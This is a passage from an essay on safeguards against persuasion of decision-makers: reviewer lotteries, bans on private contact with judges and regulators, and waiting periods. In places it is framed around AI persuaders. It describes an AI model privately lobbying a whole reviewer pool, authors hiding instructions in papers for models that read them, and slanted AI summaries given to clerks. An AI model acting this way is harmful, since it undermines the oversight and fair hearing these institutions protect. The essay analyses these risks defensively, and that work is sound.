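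The call to the supplier protects the company only if the clerk makes it personally and takes the number from a list that the model can't edit. If the model supplies the number or reports what the supplier said, the clerk is relying on the model again. The bank statement should likewise go straight from the bank to whoever reconciles the accounts. The model could still match thousands of entries, as long as it didn't also write the records and somebody checked a sample against the originals.

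## Random assignment of auditors, jurors and reviewers

A check is less effective when the person being checked can choose who carries it out, and random assignment removes that choice. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to overlook a fault. A factory assigned one of them at random will get the fault overlooked 20 per cent of the time, but a factory that can approach all five and hire one who agrees will succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent of the time.

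### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

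Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try out another system on 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
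- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'.

The colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules, which showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit and 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it, where a reading would attract little attention. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

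The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. But auditors still reported airborne particle levels just below the limit at 39 per cent of factories, while the colleges measured such levels at 14 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at factories they were assigned by lottery than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

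The factories responded by cutting pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report.

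The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on extreme readings from a few factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants. But the fall in air pollution alone was small enough to be due to chance.

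### What the lottery contributed

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the four changes separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the lottery. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A randomly assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the cost of taking measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor can keep a generous fee and take a side payment from the factory as well. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency will keep bringing in business if factories still choose their auditors.

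Of the individual parts, the bonus for accuracy has the best evidence. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the experiment, because something else could have changed between the two years.

The lottery also left time for bribery, because a factory knew who its auditor was and when the visits would take place. The rechecks were harder to prepare for because nobody at the factory or the audit firm knew which readings the colleges would repeat. If an auditor falsified the results of ten visits and each had an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, the colleges would have an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one.

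Gujarat adopted the main reforms on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's officials can decide who audits which factory. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

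### The Athenian jury lottery

In Athens in the fourth century BC, jurors learned which court they would sit in only on the day of the trial. Aristotle describes the draw in *The Athenian Constitution*. Each man who wanted to serve handed in a boxwood ticket with his name on it, and an attendant hung the tickets in rows. The lottery machine, called a kleroterion, was a stone slab with slots for the tickets and a tube that released black and white dice one at a time. The owners of a row of tickets were selected if the die for their row was white and sent home if it was black.

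Each selected juror then drew a counter marked with the letter of a court. He received a staff in that court's colour, so he would stand out in any other court. Once the courts were full, another draw decided which magistrate would preside over each. Aristotle says the purpose was that nobody should be able "to collect the jurors of his choice" in a particular court.

The Athenians also drew lots for the job of hanging up the lottery tickets, in case a permanent attendant learned to fix the results, and for the jobs of timing the speeches and counting the votes. Small draws had also proved corruptible. Some offices were once filled by lot within each deme, or local district, until the demes began selling them. Athens then moved those draws to the whole tribe, where a seller would have had to control many more people.

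After the speeches, each juror dropped one of two bronze ballots into the urn that counted, covering the end with his fingers so the litigants couldn't see which one it was. Anyone who had bribed a juror therefore couldn't check whether he had voted as promised.

### The odds for a panel of three

Suppose an organisation has 50 possible reviewers, a persuader has won over 5 of them, and the organisation draws a panel of 3 that decides by majority. There are C(50, 3) = 19,600 possible panels. The persuader gets a majority if the panel contains two of the five along with one of the other 45, or three of the five:

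[C(5, 2) × 45 + C(5, 3)] / 19,600 = (450 + 10) / 19,600 ≈ 2.3 per cent.

When a panel of three is drawn by lot from 50 people, a persuader who starts before the draw would have to win over 25 of them to have an even chance of a majority. If the organisation announces the panel weeks in advance, the persuader has to win over only two known people. The lottery protects the decision mainly before the names are announced, so it should take place as late as possible.

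The 2.3 per cent assumes that panel members don't influence one another. There is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of the five sits on the panel, and that person may persuade the other two in the meeting. Even without that influence, if a rejected proposal can go to a fresh panel each time, the chance of a friendly majority at least once in ten panels is about 21 per cent.

A larger panel helps as long as the persuader has won over less than half the pool. The table compares the panel of three with an Athenian jury of 201, the smallest size Aristotle mentions, drawn from the city's yearly pool of 6,000.

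| Share of the pool won over | Chance of a majority on a panel of 3 from 50 | Chance of a majority on a jury of 201 from 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | practically zero |
| 20% | 9.8% | practically zero |
| 40% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 65% | 99.8% |

Bribing 40 per cent of 6,000 jurors would have been very expensive and would hardly ever have worked. But the last row shows that a big jury does not protect against something that has already convinced most of the pool, whereas a panel of three would still reach a different verdict about a third of the time.

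### Random reviewers at scientific conferences

Athens could draw its jurors almost entirely by lot because it did not expect them to be experts. Scientific conferences can't assign reviewers to papers that way, since most reviewers would not understand most of the papers. At large computer-science conferences, software scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. The scores depend partly on "bids", in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review.

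Collusion rings can exploit bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they want to review. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) describes these rings as groups of reviewers and authors who coordinate so that they can review each other's papers. Reviewers who want to get a paper they dislike rejected can also use bidding to be assigned to it.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, measured how much bidding can affect which papers a reviewer gets. They added simulated bids to a dataset of 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers reconstructed from ICLR 2018, an AI conference. The reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it after bidding for it and rejecting all other papers. Even the hundredth-best match could get the paper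 more than a quarter of the time.

Their remedy is to limit the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. If S(r, p) is the match score between reviewer r and paper p, and F(r, p) is the probability that r reviews p, the software finds the probabilities that

maximise Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), with every F(r, p) ≤ Q,

where Q is the limit the organisers choose. Each paper must still get enough reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers. The software then draws an actual assignment that respects those probabilities. However cleverly a reviewer bids, the chance of getting the target paper can't exceed Q.

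With Q set at 50 per cent, the assignments kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible total match score on the ICLR data. The other 9.2 per cent represents lost expertise, though a match score is only a prediction of how well someone will review a paper. The protection is modest, since a colluder may still succeed half the time, whereas each person would have a 6 per cent chance in a simple draw of 3 reviewers from 50.

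A lower limit on each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper would protect more, but it would send more papers to reviewers who know less about them. It may also leave papers with too few reviewers. One conference in the study had 24 reviewers and needed three for each paper, but a 10 per cent limit would give each paper at most 2.4 reviewers on average.

Jecmen and colleagues also wanted to prevent two dishonest reviewers on a panel of three from outvoting the honest one, since a lone dishonest reviewer can usually be outvoted. Their method can keep people from the same group, such as a university department, off the same paper. When they divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15, this extra rule did not lower the total match score. Keeping close colleagues apart may therefore make a panel more independent with little loss in match quality, even when nobody suspects them of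 colluding.

Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how much manipulation their method prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows who is manipulating the bids. The method also does not stop reviewers from making deals after the assignment.

According to Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, the AI conference AAAI has nevertheless used the method several times, and OpenReview, a popular system for managing conferences, includes it. They also found that the method randomises less than it could. If three reviewers are equally suited to three papers, a 50 per cent limit may leave each paper with only two possible reviewers, even though giving all three an equal chance would match expertise just as well. Their version spreads the probabilities more widely, with a small loss in match score. This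 also makes it harder for authors to work out who reviewed their paper, which protects reviewers from retaliation.

#### Colluders who cannot check on each other

Randomness can also make colluders distrust one another. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) studied researchers who look for strangers on social media and agree to bid for each other's papers and give them high scores. Bids are private, so if your partner doesn't get your paper, you can't tell whether they bid and lost or never bid.

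In one simulation of a conference, the most sophisticated colluders got the paper they wanted 67.3 per cent of the time. Random assignment cut this rate to 31.1 per cent and kept 96.8 per cent of the match quality for honest reviewers. Forbidding two people to review each other's papers cut the rate only to 66.5 per cent.

When bids usually succeed, a partner who repeatedly fails to get your paper is probably cheating you, and you can end the arrangement. But when bids fail about two times in three, Xing and Brian calculate that no rule for dropping partners works, because a lenient rule lets cheats escape and a strict one drops partners who were merely unlucky. They advise conferences to publish the limit so that colluders know they can infer little from a failed bid. The secret ballot in Athens created the same difficulty for anyone buying votes.

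This evidence comes from a model, not from observed colluders, and it applies to strangers. Old friends may trust each other without checking that promises were kept. An AI persuader doesn't need to check either if the reviewer sincerely agrees with it, because the reviewer has no promise to break.

### What a lottery does against an AI persuader

Choosing people at random, late and in secret, defeats preparation aimed at particular people. The thieves who stole from Binance in October 2026 picked out an engineer from his profile on a job-hunting site and used fake interviews to gain his trust. If thieves instead needed approval from three people drawn that morning from a pool of 50, most such work would be wasted. An AI model that had studied one official's fears, habits and friendships would have the same problem.

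But an AI model may not need much preparation to persuade panel members if it can talk to them after the draw. Conversations in the AISI and Oxford experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, and in the earlier AISI study, adjusting arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive.

An AI persuader can also talk to the whole pool beforehand. Suppose it approaches all 50 reviewers and persuades each independently 48 per cent of the time, the AI's rate in the opinion experiments. A panel of three then has a 47 per cent chance of a majority in its favour, with or without the lottery. The lottery only makes the AI hold 50 conversations instead of 3. This would deter most human persuaders, but an AI can hold all 50 at once.

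Contacting more people makes secrecy harder. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of being persuaded, and one in ten of those who refuse reports the approach, a model that contacts three people has a 22 per cent chance of being reported. If it contacts 50, the chance is 98 per cent. An organisation could postpone the decision when it receives a report.

If the whole pool already uses the same model as an adviser, nobody will report it. Drawing different reviewers then does not change the advice they receive, and they may well reach the same conclusion, as Anthropic's trial suggests. Peer review may be moving in this direction. Xing and Brian cite estimates that 15 to 21 per cent of reviews at recent leading conferences showed signs of help from a language model. They also note that some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for any model that reads them. Whichever reviewers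 are drawn, these instructions reach any model they give the paper to.

A persuader may also tamper with the pool. Jecmen and colleagues mention authors who invented reviewers to get the assignment they wanted, and AI models make it easier to give an invented expert a convincing history. If a persuader who had won over 5 of 50 reviewers added ten fake ones, the chance of controlling a majority on a random panel of three would rise from 2.3 to about 15 per cent. Gujarat limits this risk by drawing only from auditors certified by the regulator.

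The draw also needs protection from tampering, especially if an AI model runs the software. The organisation could fix the list of names and the method beforehand, then use a random number that nobody involved controls, such as the result of a public lottery. It could publish the details only after the decision, so that outsiders can check the draw but can't use it to identify and influence the panel beforehand.

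Even if an organisation protects the pool and the draw, a model can still persuade the panel's members after they are drawn. Athens left little time for this, because jurors went straight from the draw to the court and voted that day. A panel that needs weeks to study a case would have to block private contact with its members from the draw until the decision.

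## Bans on private contact with judges and regulators

American law bans private contact, known as ex parte ("from one side") communication, with officials who decide certain cases. Congress extended the ban in 1976 to formal agency proceedings, in which an agency, like a court, holds a hearing and decides on the evidence presented there. Outsiders may still try to persuade the officials, but only where their opponents can hear and answer.

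### What the law requires of agencies

Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the Office of the Federal Register, bars an "interested person" outside the agency from privately discussing the merits of a case with an official involved in deciding it, and bars the official from starting such a conversation. The rule covers the agency's heads, the judge who runs the hearing, and any other employee likely to take part in the decision, so an outsider can't get around it by approaching an adviser. It takes effect no later than when the agency announces the hearing, and anyone who learns earlier that a hearing is coming must comply from then on.

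Congress wanted "interested person" to cover more than the parties to the case. According to a 1982 court ruling, the term includes anyone whose interest is greater than the general public's, such as a competitor, a public official or a campaign group, but not a member of the public who makes a casual remark. The law also lets outsiders ask about the status of a case. A Senate report warned that even these questions can be subtle attempts to influence the result, and advised officials to treat doubtful ones as violations.

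When someone breaks the ban, the official must place on the public record any written messages, a summary of anything said aloud, and any replies. The agency can order a party that knowingly broke the ban to explain why it should not lose its case. Under section 556, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the agency can decide against a party because of a knowing violation alone.

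Section 556 also requires the agency to base its decision only on a record that the parties can see, made up of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed in the case. The parties may submit evidence in reply and cross-examine witnesses. If an official relies on an important fact from outside the record, a party can ask for the chance to disprove it.

### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' case

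In 1981 the union of American air traffic controllers, PATCO, called an illegal strike. The three-member Federal Labor Relations Authority had to decide whether to end the union's right to represent the controllers. While the case was pending, one member, Applewhaite, accepted a dinner invitation from Albert Shanker, a friend who led a teachers' union. Shanker wanted to argue against a severe punishment but had not told him. They talked for about an hour and a half, mostly about other things. In the last 15 minutes or so, Shanker said that taking away the union's status would amount to "killing a union".

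That afternoon, before the dinner, Applewhaite had favoured removing the union's status for one to three years. Afterwards he spent more than two weeks trying to agree a milder penalty with the panel's chairman. They could not agree, and he voted for removal. The judge who later investigated found that the dinner had no effect on the final decision and at most a temporary effect on Applewhaite's thinking, though Applewhaite denied that it had affected him at all.

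It is hard to know who was right, and an official's own account of what influenced him is weak evidence. The analysts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent that had shaped their choices. The disclosure rule helps because an official only has to report what somebody said to him, not judge whether it changed his mind.

The third member, Frazier, asked Applewhaite about the dinner and concluded that Shanker had threatened Applewhaite's career. Shanker had made no threat. Frazier's lawyer contacted the FBI, which interviewed the panel and its staff. Putting a written summary of the dinner conversation on the public record the next morning might have prevented the misunderstanding.

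The appeals court said that Shanker had behaved unacceptably and that Applewhaite should have ended the discussion, but it let the decision stand. Private contact does not automatically void an agency's decision. A court considers how serious the contact was, whether it may have affected the result, whether the party behind it gained from the decision, and whether opponents had a chance to answer. The union had lost anyway, and Shanker's arguments were much like those the union had already made openly.

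The court also noted that Congress expected agencies to dismiss a party's claim only rarely. A persuader might therefore think a private approach worth the risk, especially if nobody is likely to report it. The penalties do little to deter someone like Shanker, who was not a party and had no claim to lose.

Applewhaite did better with a call from the transport secretary, Drew Lewis, who wanted a quick decision. Applewhaite interrupted to say that Lewis would have to file a written request. The government's aviation agency filed one that afternoon, asking the panel to cut a 25-day deadline to 7 days. The union asked for 60 days in reply, and the panel settled on 19. Requiring a written request let the union answer the secretary's argument, and Applewhaite did not have to decide during the call whether it was a good one. The court would still have preferred the panel to put the call itself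 on the record.

### Judges and jurors

Judges work under similar rules. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* require a judge who receives a private message about the substance of a case to tell the parties promptly what it contained. The judge must also supervise court staff so that they don't break the rule.

In 2017, while a federal appeals court was considering whether to reinstate President Trump's travel ban, emails about the case flooded the judges' inboxes before the court's technicians could filter them out. The court had to notify all the parties (*Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies*, 2017). Filtering makes sense at that scale because nobody can answer thousands of messages one by one, and an AI model could make each message different.

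The Massachusetts rules also forbid judges to investigate the facts themselves. Although a clerk who pays a company's bills should phone the supplier instead of trusting the documents, courts leave the checking to the parties, who can dispute each other's findings. A judge who searched the internet alone might find a page that one side had planted, and the other side wouldn't know to challenge it. But this arrangement only works if the opponent has the money and motive to check. If both parties want the same bad result, or one can't afford an expert, a false claim may go unanswered.

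Jurors face tighter limits. American judges usually tell them not to discuss the case with anyone, including each other, until they begin deliberating, and not to look anything up. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court said courts should presume that private contact with a juror about the case is harmful unless the government shows otherwise. Lower courts disagree about how strong that presumption still is. The presumption is stricter than the test in the PATCO case, perhaps because jurors give no reasons for a higher court to review.

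Maine's rule on these contacts, *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.9*, still allows a judge to receive private reports that a juror has been talking improperly about the case. People need a way to report a persuader without first going through those the persuader may have won over.

Courts also limit how much each side can argue. In federal appeals, each side's main brief can normally be up to 13,000 words, and the Supreme Court usually gives each side half an hour to speak. Agencies are supposed to exclude evidence that is "unduly repetitious". In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuader lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

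A 13,000-word brief is about 44 times as long as the AI's average message in those experiments, so the word limit alone would not stop a model from packing in claims. The timetable is probably a stronger safeguard, because it gives the other side weeks to check the claims. The other side also gets the same number of words to answer them, and the judge can read the two briefs side by side.

### Public and private messages in theory

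Economists have studied how much a persuader gains by talking to each member of a group separately. Their work builds on a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which the persuader chooses what study to carry out and must report the result honestly. The listener knows how the study works and updates their beliefs correctly. Even so, the persuader can gain by choosing a lenient study that often misses faults.

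*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) applies this to a committee. A government wants to ban cars on certain days and needs two of the three committee members to agree. All three want to approve the ban only if it would benefit society. They initially put the chance of that at 30 per cent, and each consents if their own message raises it to at least 50 per cent.

Suppose there are 100 such proposals, 30 good and 70 bad. A study that always revealed the truth would get only the 30 good ones approved. A lenient study could pass all 30 good ones and also 30 of the bad ones. If the government publishes the results, members know that a pass is right exactly half the time, which is enough for them to consent, so the government gets 60 proposals approved. It can't do better when the results are public, because if the study passed a 31st bad proposal, a pass would no longer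 convince anyone.

In private, the government can send a different message to each member. It still tells all three to approve every good proposal, so each member can receive up to 30 false "approve" messages before such messages stop being convincing. That makes 90 false messages in total. A bad proposal needs only two votes, so the government sends false messages to two members and tells the third to reject. The 90 false messages are enough to pass 45 bad proposals. With the 30 good ones, the government now wins 75 times out of 100.

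The same reasoning works for any k-of-n rule. If the chance that a proposal is good is *q*, each approver can receive false messages at most a fraction *q* of the time. The *n* approvers can together receive *nq*, and each bad proposal uses up *k* of them. The persuader's highest chance of success is therefore

P = q + nq/k = q × (1 + n/k), up to a maximum of 1.

Under a two-of-five rule, passing all 70 bad proposals takes 140 false messages, and the approvers can receive 150, so the persuader always wins. The last column of the table is for approvers who also consider how the others will vote.

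| Rule | Public message | Private messages | Private messages, approvers consider others' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 2-of-5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 3-of-5 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 4-of-5 | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Unanimity | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A persuader gains nothing from contacting approvers privately when approval must be unanimous, because every approver has to receive each false message anyway. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) shows that this also holds when approvers care about different aspects of a project.

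However, under unanimity the persuader still wins 60 per cent of the time, no matter how many approvers there are. Requiring an extra signature helps when each signer might independently resist, but here the approvers all respond correctly to the same slanted study. If they all required 80 per cent confidence, the study could pass only 7.5 bad proposals in 100, and the persuader would win 37.5 per cent of the time with a public message. With private messages under the two-of-five rule, the persuader would win about 49 per cent of the time instead of always.

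#### Coordinated messages and approvers who compare them

Much of the gain in the two-of-three example comes from coordination. If the government commissioned three lenient studies that made their mistakes independently, and sent one to each member, it would win only 58 per cent of the time, slightly less than in public. Some bad proposals would get three false messages when two would be enough, and others would get only one, which is too few. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, found in a similar model that a persuader never does better in private than in public. But a low threshold can make up for poor coordination. Under two-of-five, the government would win about 80 per cent of the time with independent messages of this kind.

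The members can undo the coordination by comparing messages. Suppose two of the three do so before they vote. For 30 of the 45 bad proposals that would have passed, one of the two has a "reject" message. The government never sends that message about a good proposal, so both members vote no, and the government's success rate falls from 75 to 45 per cent. If the government expected the two to compare messages, it could redesign the study and raise its success rate to 60 per cent, the public rate. It could not do better than that, because the two would always vote alike and so decide the result.

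If a full public record is impractical, an organisation could still gain a good deal by letting decision-makers see some of the messages sent to each other. How much it gains depends on who sees which messages. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies the cases between fully public and fully private messages, and *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) examines what a persuader loses when listeners see some of each other's messages.

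Sharing also depends on honesty, and Bardhi and Guo point out that approvers who want different things may not tell each other the truth. They add that there can be a stable outcome in which everyone talks but still votes on their own private message. A rule that puts the original messages on the record doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pass them on.

### Approvers who reason about each other's votes

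A careful committee member might see through the private messages without comparing them. Suppose she is told to approve. If the proposal is good, the other two have also been told to approve, and it will pass whatever she does. If it is bad, only one other member has been told to approve, and her vote decides the outcome. Her vote matters only when the proposal is bad, so she should vote no, even though her message on its own is right half the time.

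Kerman and colleagues show that the government can adapt by sending each false message to one more member than it needs. No single vote then decides the result, so no member has a reason to depart from their message. This uses up false messages faster, and unless the rule is unanimity, the highest chance of success becomes q × (1 + n/(k + 1)). Under two-of-three it falls to 60 per cent, no higher than in public. Under two-of-five it is still 80 per cent, because the government has five members to choose from.

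Those figures apply when a member consents only if her own message convinces her and consenting also makes sense given the others' votes. Bardhi and Guo find that if members drop the first condition and think only about the cases in which their vote matters, a persuader can win practically every time under any rule short of unanimity.

For example, the government might put 1,000 proposals to the committee of three. It tells all three members to approve 985 of them, good or bad. For the other 15, of which 10 are good, it tells only two members to approve. A member who is told to approve knows that her vote matters only in those 15 cases, and two-thirds of them are good, so she approves. All 1,000 proposals pass, although 700 are bad. Had she judged each proposal only by how likely it was to be good given her message, she would have put the chance at about 30 per cent and refused.

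Few officials reason like this, and the result requires each to expect the others to follow their messages, so it is better read as a warning about what the voting rule permits than as a forecast. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) similarly finds that in large elections a persuader can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting that no voter has reason to depart from. The persuader does not need detailed knowledge of the voters, so a ban on collecting personal data about approvers would not remove the danger.

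*Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) makes the more realistic assumption that voting for the proposal has a personal downside for each voter. Private messages still help the persuader, but they can't guarantee success if no voter, deciding alone and without persuasion, would approve the proposal. An organisation might create such a downside by recording who consented and asking them to account for decisions that turn out badly, though that could also make them reluctant to approve good proposals.

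Bardhi and Guo also find that the persuader can't be certain of winning if each approver is shown evidence only about the aspect she is responsible for, which is a reason to favour separation of duties.

### Where a public record falls short

Public messages protect the committee well in these examples partly because its members want the same thing. Suppose instead that a new road would benefit two of three districts by £1 million each and cost the third £3 million, and nobody knows which district would lose. Each district's official expects an average loss of about £333,000, so all three oppose the road. If the persuader truthfully announces which district would lose, the other two officials vote for the road. It therefore always passes under majority rule, though a unanimity rule would have stopped it. The districts end up £1 million worse off in total, even though everyone heard the same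 accurate message.

The model also leaves out the opponent, who is the main reason for having a public record. An opponent helps less if officials treat the opponent's silence as a sign that a proposal is good. Suppose, in the example with 100 proposals, that an opponent can expose half of the bad proposals that pass the study. If officials still judge the study by itself, 15 bad proposals get through instead of 30, and the persuader's success rate falls to 45 per cent.

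But officials may begin to infer that an unchallenged proposal is probably sound. The persuader can then use an even more lenient study that passes 60 bad proposals. The opponent exposes 30 of them, the other 30 get through, and the persuader's success rate returns to 60 per cent. To push it lower, the opponent would have to expose more than 57 per cent of bad proposals. Penalising the persuader for each exposed proposal would make this strategy less attractive.

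In practice the opponent probably matters more than this, because persuaders can lie and listeners make mistakes. In the AI persuasion experiments, where nobody contradicted the claims, false ones persuaded people about as well as true ones.

### The costs of banning private contact

The most obvious drawback is lost information. Bardhi and Guo note that regulators often depend on the industry they regulate for expertise, and a company may explain a problem more frankly in a meeting than in a public filing that its competitors can read. Congress did not apply the strict ban to everything agencies do. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, explains in a notice (*Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings*, vLex) that most federal rules come out of an informal process with looser requirements. The Board's predecessor had treated private contact in that process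 as no less improper than in any other proceeding, but the Board chose to allow such meetings and require their disclosure.

That compromise keeps most of the information, but a summary written afterwards may leave out the argument that mattered most or make a misleading claim sound more careful than it was. A recording would be better evidence of what was said, although people might speak less freely.

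Enforcing the ban also takes time. In an earlier ruling, available on Justia, the court in the PATCO case said it had sped the case up because of public concern about the strike, but the suspected private contact proved a "formidable obstacle to an immediate decision". Investigating it led to a hearing of almost two weeks in March 1982 and another round of argument in April. The investigation concerned 15 minutes of conversation that, according to the judge, had not changed the result. An opponent could make such allegations to cause delay.

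A persuader who is barred from contacting a decision-maker privately may also approach the staff. The agency rule covers employees involved in the decision, and judges must supervise their staff. But officials need to talk to their assistants in confidence, and Maine's rule does not require judges to disclose conversations with their law clerks. If a persuader reaches a clerk unnoticed, the judge may hear the argument as the clerk's own advice.

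An AI assistant might influence a decision in the same way without anyone approaching the clerk. Suppose a clerk asks a model to summarise both sides' briefs, and the summary favours one side. The parties don't see the summary, so neither can object to it. The agency ban was written for contact with people outside the agency, and it doesn't clearly cover a tool the agency has chosen.

It is also unclear how the ban applies to a model that contacts officials on its own initiative. The law's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other organisations, but not software. A company that used a model to lobby officials in private would break the law by knowingly causing the contact. If the model lobbied them without the company's knowledge, a lawyer could argue that nobody had broken the rule and that the official therefore had no duty to disclose the message.

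An agency could close both gaps with a broader rule requiring officials to record any message about the merits from outside the agency, whoever or whatever sent it, and any AI-written summary they relied on. The parties could then challenge the summary as they would a witness. Officials would lose some privacy while forming their views, so the agency might exempt their own notes and drafts.

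## Waiting periods and cancellation rights

A cooling-off period is a required delay before a decision takes effect, or a time in which people can still undo it. It guarantees an official who has heard only one side of a case some time to hear the other before the decision is final.

A delay can give a passing state of mind time to fade, new information time to arrive, and other people time to step in. The state of mind may fade on its own. New information helps only if it arrives before the period ends, and other people can step in only if they know about the decision and have the power to stop it.

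### Handgun waiting periods

Many American states have made handgun buyers wait, usually two to seven days, before they receive the gun. The idea is that rage and suicidal impulses often pass quickly. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) tested the policy's effect using state laws and death records from 1970 to 2014. Because states adopted and dropped waiting periods at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted one with the change elsewhere in the same years. They also adjusted for background-check laws, poverty, income, alcohol consumption and age.

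One study estimated that waiting periods for gun purchases cut gun homicides by 17 per cent, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state. It also estimated that they cut gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent, but that result did not hold up when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend.

States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ in other ways, such as policing. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that required a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. It imposed new waiting periods on 19 states, and the estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17 per cent. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so people did not seem to switch weapons.

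A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), found almost no effect on gun homicide. It estimated that five years after a state adopted a waiting period, its gun homicide rate was 0.99 times what it would otherwise have been, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.87 to 1.14. That interval excludes a 17 per cent fall, which would be 0.83.

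Luca and colleagues compare average death rates over all the years with and without a law, so unrelated changes many years later can affect the estimate. Schell and colleagues look at year-to-year changes in the first five years, and chose their method by testing several on simulated data. But they assumed that no single law was likely to change gun deaths by more than about 20 per cent, which pulls their estimates somewhat towards zero. The 17 per cent figure is far from settled. Four years earlier, *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from RAND, the research organisation where Schell works, had rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides as moderate.

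The studies agree more closely on suicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 per cent, with no significant rise in suicides by other means. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley put the fall at about 5 per cent, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social-science data archive ICPSR. Schell and colleagues estimate a fall of 2 per cent, but their estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, so giving a state of mind time to pass should matter most here.

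Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, tested more directly whether the wish to buy a gun fades. Demand for guns jumped across the United States for six months from late 2012, and handgun sales rose less in states where buyers had to wait. A delay of a few days should hardly deter people with lasting reasons for wanting a gun. The extra trip may have put off some buyers, but the result suggests that others lost interest.

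The waits also gave other people time to act. The Brady Act's five-day wait was meant to let police check the buyer's background. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* points out that police can also use a wait to look for people buying a gun for someone banned from owning one. Because the Brady Act introduced checks and delays together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

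### Three days to cancel a purchase

An approver who has heard a persuasive case is more like a customer who has just listened to a good salesman than like someone in a rage. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule from the 1970s, Americans can cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers within three days. The rule's supporters expected the sales talk to influence customers less once the seller had left. The European Union gives buyers 14 days to cancel online and other distance purchases.

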